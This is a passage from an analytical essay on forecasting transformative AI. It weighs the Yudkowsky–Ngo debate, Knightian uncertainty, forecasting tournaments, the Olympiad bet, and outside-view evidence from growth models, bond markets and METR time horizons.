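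Yudkowsky replied that most of expected utility theory's predictions are so obvious that people had already made them for shallower reasons. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. Everyone already knew that, but evolution explains why people don't have a passion for rolling down hills instead. He added that there are only two major examples of general intelligence, natural selection and human beings, and that people who modestly refuse to draw conclusions from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it.

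Ngo objected that when an elegant theory fits the known facts, people have often greatly overestimated how much those facts support it. He thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this mistake. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who, rather than lamenting the lack of an experimentally tested forest theory, tries to work out which way is north and then walks with less confidence than he would have with a map. Ngo replied that he had never recommended helplessness. He said he was pointing out a large warning sign, and that Yudkowsky was denying that such signs exist.

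Yudkowsky and Ngo are both right that explaining facts people already knew can support a theory. But how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on the alternative. The fact that people enjoy sex is strong evidence for evolution if the alternative is that organisms might want anything at all. The fact that people look for ways around regulations favours expected utility theory over the idea that they act at random, but nobody in this debate believes they do. Ngo's view, that the theory may not describe future AI very well, predicts the same behaviour in people, so the likelihood ratio between his view and Yudkowsky's is about 1 to 1.

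Some readers of the exchange thought Ngo was asking for the wrong thing. One said that a theory such as thermodynamics follows from more basic laws, so you have to show which step fails and can't dismiss the theory just by asking for its track record. Another offered an advance prediction about bacteria, which can make many of the substances they need in several ways. If bacteria use resources efficiently, it should be possible to give each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. An exception should turn out to have some undiscovered use, and if it had none, that would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed this as the sort of example he had wanted. It would show that the theory is useful in biology, but someone would still have to show that it applies to AI.

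Adam Shimi's December 2021 essay *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* defends Yudkowsky differently, by comparing his claims to the law that rules out perpetual motion machines. With such a law you can seldom predict exactly what will happen, but you can predict that a whole range of proposals will fail, and a single working machine would refute it. Yudkowsky's later dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a similar point. In it, an investment fund's spokesman calls the theory that the fund is a fraud unfalsifiable, because it doesn't settle whether the fund will go bust within two years. That would be a silly reason to dismiss the theory. However, many people have seen such frauds collapse, whereas nobody has yet seen what a superhuman AI does.

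A commenter on Shimi's essay made the best case for caution. Yudkowsky had told people that they couldn't understand until they had done the homework, and that he couldn't tell them what the homework was. Even if that is true, an outsider learns only that an intelligent person who has long thought about the subject, and has been right about some things, is very confident. Another commenter noted that Einstein, whom Yudkowsky admires for reasoning his way to general relativity, spent over a year on a mistaken approach. He abandoned it partly because his calculations didn't fit the observed orbit of Mercury. Ngo said that Yudkowsky should feel free to trust his own intuitions, and that the question was what other people should believe if they lacked the time to acquire those intuitions.

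### How the theory has fared so far

Yudkowsky's history supports a discount. His early writing stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Then AI became far more capable simply because companies trained larger systems with more computing power. In the conversation, he said his argument had been correct about its own subject, but something else had happened first. He accepted that he might be wrong about other things in the same way. Ngo replied that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the theory less relevant. An argument can therefore be sound as theory and still fail as a forecast, so the "chance it is sound" in the mixing formula has to cover both the theory and this premise.

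Ngo also asked how likely it was that humanity would be saved by a "miracle", Yudkowsky's term for some unexpected development. Yudkowsky said less than 10%, and since he saw little other hope, that implies a credence in catastrophe above 90%. This is high for someone with only a rough idea of where things are heading. If his theory makes catastrophe 99% likely when it applies, and the chance is 5% when it doesn't, he would have to be at least 90% sure that it applies. If the chance is 80% even when the theory doesn't apply, he need only be about 53% sure. His confidence might therefore come from the theory or from a very pessimistic starting point, and criticism of the theory would address only the first.

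Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a test in a later conversation, published in February 2022. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that wrote surprisingly fluent text, was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. Ngo had been asking about this kind of credit. When he asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, Yudkowsky couldn't think of any in particular. He said he didn't claim that his theory could predict such things.

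Ngo then predicted that AI could do mathematics with "shallow" thinking, roughly pattern-matching without general intelligence, because mathematics is like the board game Go. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics, but we can't tell from this which of them was right, because Yudkowsky also thought that mathematics was shallower than science. They differed more over science. Yudkowsky doubted that people would get correct scientific papers out of shallow systems within five years, though he couldn't rule it out. He also thought that if an AI did learn to do such work, it had probably stopped being shallow. Without an agreed test for shallowness, he could explain either result. A prediction is useful only if both sides state what they expect to see and they expect different things.

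Ngo had referred Yudkowsky to an essay by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, which argues that AI will transform the economy more gradually. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had held that essay to the same demand for advance predictions. The complaint was fair, because anyone who discounts arguments for a sudden catastrophe for lacking a track record should apply the same discount to arguments for a gentle transition. The conclusion then depends on the prior and any evidence that favours one side.

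By the end, Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, and Ngo said that fitting old data was important evidence. They did not settle how much confidence a theory deserves when it only fits old data. Ngo's answer is better for an outsider, who can't check whether Yudkowsky derived his conclusions correctly. The theory should still raise the outsider's confidence, but not from a low prior to 90%.

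### Talking past each other

Ngo came to think that much of the argument had been a waste of time. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo (2023) blames this on two different habits of reporting probabilities. *Knightian Uncertainty* explains that the term, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes cases where people can imagine the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Ngo uses it more loosely, for flaws and gaps in a person's model that the model can't account for, and he puts numbers on it.

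People who follow inside view norms report what their model implies, while those who follow Knightian norms first adjust for what the model may have missed. Under Knightian norms, someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10, 20 or 30%. A person in 1823 trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have considered every science they knew and missed computer science, which didn't exist yet. A question can also turn out to be a bad one. For example, if all humans have merged with machines a thousand years from now, it is unclear whether humans are extinct.

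Suppose two people share a model that makes catastrophe 90% likely, and both think there is a 40% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. They agree about everything, but one reports the model's 90% and the other reports 56%, which allows for the model being wrong. In Ngo's example, one person announces a 90% chance of catastrophe, the other objects that nobody can predict the future that well, and both get frustrated without ever discussing the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo suggests saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead of "we're all going to die". Someone who wants to give a number can say "90% on my inside view", so that listeners know they still have to adjust it themselves.

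This resembles Gregory Lewis's two credences, but Lewis adjusts for other people's opinions. Ngo's adjustment would be just as necessary if everybody agreed or you were the only person in the world. He would base its size on the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long you have thought about the subject and how many successful predictions you have made.

He admits that people often do this carelessly. Suppose you give 60% to catastrophe, 10% to survival and 30% to possibilities your model doesn't cover. Many people would report a 60% chance of catastrophe, in effect counting the whole 30% as survival because they think the pessimists have the burden of proof. Someone who put the burden on the optimists could report 90%. Neither is a reasonable default. The 30% should be divided according to what you would believe without the model, which is your prior.

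Readers pointed out that this can make uncertainty less reassuring than it sounds. In the discussion under *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, one wrote that doubting his own predictions made him more pessimistic, since it would be harder to make AI safe if nobody could foresee how it would develop. Another replied that doubting a model is reassuring only if your prior is, and that his wasn't. With a prior of 50% instead of 5%, the second person in the example above would report 74% instead of 56%. Two people can therefore agree that a theory is shaky and still disagree about the risk because their priors differ, and more criticism of the theory won't resolve that disagreement.

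Ngo thinks the adjustment seldom affects what people should do, because it is hard to plan for something you can't conceive of. But he says it matters when someone is choosing between a remedy for one particular danger and preparing generally for the unexpected.

Another reader wanted people who appeal to Knightian uncertainty to explain why nobody can know, as explicitly as others argue for AI risk. Critics can attack each step of a twelve-step argument for AI risk, but they have no steps to attack when someone just says "nobody can know that." The reader gave pinball as a model. Under certain assumptions, you can show that nobody could predict the ball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, though a skilled player can still keep it in play.

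## Have modest forecasters been more accurate?

Modest forecasters have done best in the cases that least resemble AI. Researchers have tested forecasters by recording their predictions and waiting to see what happened. They have done this often for everyday projects, fairly often for politics and only a little for AI.

### Theses and railways

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested whether people in general plan as badly as Kahneman's curriculum team did. In one study, 37 psychology students predicted how long their final-year theses would take. On average they said 34 days and took 55 or 56. Their average estimate for how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible was 49 days, still about a week too short.

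Students were too optimistic about their own work but not about other people's. When they thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and hardly mentioned how earlier work had gone. They blamed past delays on one-off bad luck. The optimism disappeared when researchers told them to connect their past experience with the new prediction. In two later experiments with 322 participants, people recalled usually finishing slightly later than predicted, but this didn't make them less optimistic about their next project. Like Seymour Fox, people often know how past projects went but don't use that knowledge in their forecasts.

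Planning in more detail can make a forecast worse. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which some people wrote down exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, while others simply named a date. The detailed planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas and the others about four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. For projects broadly similar to past ones, Yudkowsky recommends asking how long the past ones took and accepting the answer even if it sounds "hideously long", though he rejects this method for AI.

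Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a procedure. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains that he and his colleagues compared the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of finished projects. A planner can then raise a new estimate by enough to have covered most of the past overruns. In 2004 guidance for Britain's Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg recommended adding 40% to the estimate for a railway to get an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to get an 80% chance.

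A railway planner doesn't need to know why railways go over budget, but does need the forecasts and results of many similar past projects. Nobody has a sample like that for technologies that transform the world.

### A few months of world politics

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, co-led by Philip Tetlock, entered thousands of volunteers. The most accurate 2% became the first "superforecasters", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the tournament as evidence that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than a baseline.

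The project also ran an experiment in which some volunteers took a course of less than an hour that taught them to look for comparable cases and base rates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that over four years their error scores were 6 to 11% better than those of volunteers who didn't take the course. That is a good result for such a short course, but the difference isn't large. It would reduce an error score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The course also taught other habits, such as averaging several estimates, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from base rates.

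A base rate is hard to beat on questions like whether a president will leave office within six months. Forecasters can count many past presidents, and those who say "probably not" are usually right. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions like this.

### Old predictions about technology

Forecasts of technology decades ahead are harder to score. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on one attempt. Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI may make this the most important century in history, asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to check the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they had thought about developments somewhat like AI and hadn't become famous just for being right, which avoids the problem with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story.

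After about eight weeks of work by Arb, Karnofsky concluded that the writers had done about as well as you would expect of reasonably thoughtful people attempting something. He argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that even if forecasts of transformative AI are merely as good as Asimov's, people should pay them far more attention than they do.

In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu instead sampled from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that their record was quite bad. He also thinks their poor record counts against people who now plan around events decades away. Both verdicts could be correct, since the samples differ.

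The scoring is also open to argument. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, so Heinlein was right if he meant the first human spaceflight, but not if he meant routine travel. Even an agreed hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record would be superb if each event had seemed 10% likely beforehand, but poor if each had seemed 90% likely.

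In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. Over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If people have been saying for decades that human-level AI is about twenty years away, the same prediction today is little evidence that it will arrive then. But the predictions in the study predate modern AI, and forecasts based on measurements of current systems need to be scored separately.

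*Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression formed by reading many old technology predictions, not a systematic count. Sensible, well-informed people of each period almost always underestimated what would become possible. Futurists judged what was possible much better but often expected it too soon, and hardly anyone foresaw the social effects. If that is right, a modest person is more likely to be wrong about whether a machine can be built, while a futurist is more likely to be wrong about when it will be built.

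### The tournament of 2022

The best direct test on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then argued with others in their own group, worked in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasons. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

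The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI tests, and on all four the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a lower probability than the experts had.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
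| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities. The chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', so the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four results are closely related, since one unexpectedly good way of training language models could produce them all. If we treat them as a single result and take the geometric mean of the four ratios, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right figure is between these two, probably nearer to 3. That is a reason to trust these superforecasters less about the next AI test, but it is far from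 showing that their methods fail.

Forecasters had made similar mistakes before. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked forecasts of AI performance on tests from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

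Across all 38 questions in the tournament, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, because caution helped on subjects other than AI. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, but the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who doubted every claim of rapid progress would have done well on climate and badly on AI.

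Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, matched or beat the typical participant over the whole set of questions. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as Gregory Lewis would expect. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

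### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad question is especially useful because Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already argued about it. In November 2021 they identified it as a question they could both give a probability for. In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a probability below 8% to an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to AI having that ability by the end of 2025.

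In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold standard, and Christiano later agreed that the answer was yes. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so the result favored Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, or one "bit" of credit, as Christiano's post had stated in advance. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have favored Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. The superforecasters had given 2.3%, so the result favored Yudkowsky over them by about 7 to 1.

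He deserves the credit, but at 16% he still thought AI would probably fall short. Many people had given higher odds. One commenter gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. One bettor in a play-money market on the question found it at 58% and pushed it down to 40%. Some of the confident forecasters who did best here had no particular theory of how AI would end.

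Christiano thought a gold medal might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. After the result came in, one reader said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

### One solution in twenty-five years

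In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, LEAP, a harder question about mathematics: how likely was AI to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems? The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the original seven in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave at least 50%.

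Many of those with low estimates relied on the base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, over five years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, objected that the problems are much older than the prize. If each had been open for about a hundred years, mathematicians had solved one in 700 problem-years. The six remaining problems over five years make 30 problem-years, so the chance falls to about 4%.

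Mayland nevertheless gave 40% by 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said his company was perhaps a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Moving from 4% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of 16, and moving from 18% takes a ratio of 3. Mayland didn't calculate these ratios, but he did what a moderately modest person should do when he found a base rate, questioned it, and then let evidence about the case move him a long way. Forecasters with high estimates mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

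Others were more doubtful. One expert on the panel quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems. By November 2025, 230 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), and their combined forecast was 38%.

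Forecasters with low estimates can get good scores even if AI solves one of the problems. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, and it took more than seven years to recognise the only one it has accepted. Mayland knew about this rule and gave only a 2% chance of recognition by 2027. Suppose that an AI's correct proof came out in 2026. The institute couldn't recognise it by the end of 2027, so his squared error would be 0.02², or 0.0004. If the question had asked only whether a correct proof would exist, the same forecast would have an error of 0.98², or 0.96. His forecast was skilful because he answered the question as written. But a reader who saw only the score might conclude that he had rightly doubted AI's ability at mathematics. The same could happen with the 2030 question if the institute is slow.

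A similar difficulty affects Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), where in June 2026 the median forecast of 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a proof that a mathematician and an AI found together might not count.

### How the bold forecasters did

So far, cautious forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. A fair comparison should also include people who expected very fast progress, since their forecasts have been scored too.

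In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were good on most tests of AI ability. The table compares these forecasts with the best scores known while the survey was open, which someone expecting no change would have predicted.

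| Test | No-change forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On these questions, the AI enthusiasts' median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points, while the no-change forecast, which had beaten most of the tournament's participants, missed by 30.

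The enthusiasts did worse outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the survey than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

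The AI Futures Project, which made this year's very confident forecast, has also checked its earlier work. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and colleagues estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than forecast.

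At 65% of the planned pace, everything takes about 1.5 times as long (1/0.65). That overrun of about 50% is close to what Flyvbjerg would add to the estimated cost of a railway. It is an ordinary planning error that a modest critic could reasonably have predicted.

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters. She wrote on the EA Forum that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores for 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she made a new forecast. The best AI could then succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. This "time horizon" had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth seemed a bit faster, so she raised her forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was too low.

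She also made ten predictions about particular tasks. For each of five subjects, she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing during 2026 and a harder one with a 20% chance. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had decisively passed the easier mathematical test, because several systems had perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. The harder test was to produce a paper publishable in a top journal. She judged that AI had passed it at least in spirit, because AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, though some people doubted that an AI could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper. But AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party.

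### A base rate for growth

These results don't show that base rates fail for AI, because a forecast based on past records can still predict large change. Mayland, for example, relied on records at every step to forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He started with the 0.27% they provided at the end of 2024. That share had been roughly doubling each year, and after checking this trend against other technologies, he assumed it would continue. This gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, a 64-fold increase in six years. The experts' median for 2027 was higher still, at 7.3%.

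People who appeal to the outside view often treat "use the record" as if it meant "expect things to stay as they are". The two give nearly the same forecast in a slow-moving field, but not in AI, because the record includes both the level of a test score and its rate of growth, and a forecaster has to choose which to hold constant. Strong modesty gives no reason to prefer either. The evidence since 2021 favours holding the growth rate constant. People who extended trends made moderate errors in both directions, while those who expected the level to stay the same, or who assumed machines couldn't do hard mathematics, made large errors in one direction.

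Trends also break, so extrapolating them is only a better starting point. Scores can't rise above 100%, and the forecasters who overestimated SWE-bench Verified partly did so because they expected scores to climb quickly to that ceiling. If companies could no longer afford much larger systems, a trend-follower would keep predicting growth for a while after it had slowed. The period since 2021 is short and contains no long slowdown, so it doesn't show how trend-followers would perform in one. We would know more if someone scored the same methods on fields that grew quickly and then stalled, as nuclear power and supersonic flight did.

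The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters surveyed in the spring of 2026 predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, and the record at the time was 1.5. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had since the previous summer. Moderate modesty should lead to this kind of revision, though the superforecasters took several years to make it.

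It is harder to know what this implies about transformative AI. Cotra points out that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, whereas organizing a wedding involves caterers who don't answer and guests who change their minds. Forecasters who are right about tests can therefore be wrong about the economy, as they were about revenue, although in that case they expected too little.

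Accuracy about AI's abilities is even weaker evidence about who is right on catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. With so few questions, the comparison could have missed a modest link. But there is also no strong reason to expect one, since someone can predict that a machine will solve six hard problems without having any opinion about whether it would obey the people who built it. Someone who gives Yudkowsky more weight on AI and mathematics after the Olympiad doesn't have to give him the same extra weight on extinction.

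More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

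## What does the outside view say about when transformative AI will arrive?

An outside view can lead you to expect transformative AI within about three years, in the 2040s, or not this century. The forecast depends on whether you look at how earlier technologies spread, how fast economies have grown, what investors pay for bonds, or how quickly AI's test results are improving.

### Forty years of electric motors

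*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI may matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions, but that its effects will take decades. So he and Kapoor could accept that transformative AI is coming and still reject a forecast that it will arrive in 2030.

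Electricity shows why they expect a long wait. American factories could buy electric power in the 1880s, but as the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

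Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and then people and organisations change how they work. The first stage can be very fast without speeding up the third. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

This is a good reference class in some ways, because economists have studied several such technologies closely. But every case in it is a tool that people had to work out how to use. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "the effects will be gradual" to "AI is like past technologies". Sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory, which an electric motor couldn't do.

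In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the comparison with electricity "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but his view is a form of moderate modesty because he treats the comparison as a starting point that evidence could change.

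### A steady century and a long acceleration

Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. If none of those inventions raised growth for long, it seems reasonable to expect that AI won't either.

Over ten thousand years the record looks very different. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a curve to estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out the random shocks in his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, Y:

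growth rate = a × Y^B

If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's estimate of B was above zero, so each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 23 years, as it would at 3% growth, and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the last, the total time is 23 + 15.3 + 10.2 + …, which never exceeds 69 years. In the model, output therefore becomes infinite before the end of the century. Roodman's median date for this was 2047, earlier than in the example because his curve implies that the economy should already be growing faster than it is.

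No economy can become infinite, so the model must fail at some point, but it is a useful reminder that growth hasn't always been steady. A common explanation for the long acceleration is that larger populations had more ideas, which made it possible to feed even more people. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can turn money directly into more AI workers. A company that doubles its factories and its AI workers should roughly double its output. Any new ideas raise output further, and the company can spend some of the proceeds on more AI workers.

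Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a separate 2021 report on explosive growth, which he defined as growth of at least 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. They asked what would happen if AI could replace most human labour, which leaves open when it will be able to.

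The long record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because output figures for 5000 BC are guesses and there is only one world history to fit. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil responds to the objection that such curves flatten by arguing that each technology levels off but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. But this argument could be used to explain away any slowdown.

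The two growth records conflict because one starts in about 1870 and the other in 10,000 BC. A strongly modest forecaster has to pick a starting date and ignore the other record. It is better to give both some weight, but more to the recent one, because its data are good and it describes the economy that AI is entering.

### What bond investors seem to expect

In an essay of January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. In either case people would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. A standard formula is

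real interest rate = impatience + (θ × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, θ equal to 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Real investors would be unsure, which changes the answer a great deal. Suppose a ten-year bond's repayment would be worth almost nothing if AI transformed the world first. An investor who gave that transformation a 90% chance would pay only a tenth of the usual price, which adds about 23 percentage points to the bond's yearly yield (−ln 0.1 divided by 10). A 10% chance adds only about one point. In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2%, so investors can't have given transformation close to a 90% chance, but they could have given it several per cent.

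One objection is that bond traders can't easily profit from being right about transformative AI, because they couldn't collect if it destroyed the world and would hardly need the money if it made everyone rich. Chow and his colleagues reply that someone who expects transformative AI could still gain by borrowing at low rates and spending the money now. Another objection is that people who fear losing their wages may save more, which would hold interest rates down even if they expected transformative AI.

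In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a newer test, using American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they would be expected to rise if the releases had persuaded investors that transformative AI was near. But the test covered few releases, and the most surprising evidence about AI came later.

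Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who consider AI a normal technology like to cite markets, while those who expect it to remake or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Both groups are deferring to the opinions of a crowd. Bond prices reflect traders' opinions rather than a record of similar past cases, although people often call them an outside view, and most bond traders know more about central banks than about AI. Their prices are good evidence that belief in imminent transformation isn't widespread among people with money at stake, but weaker evidence that the belief is wrong.

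### Doubling every 3.6 months

METR's tests measure the time horizon that Cotra tried to forecast, which is the length of task AI completes about half the time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after 6.2 more doublings, in the autumn of 2028.

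METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the same 6.2 doublings would take until mid-2030. So even people who agree to extend the curve must decide how much of its history to use, just as they must with economic growth. METR also warned in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

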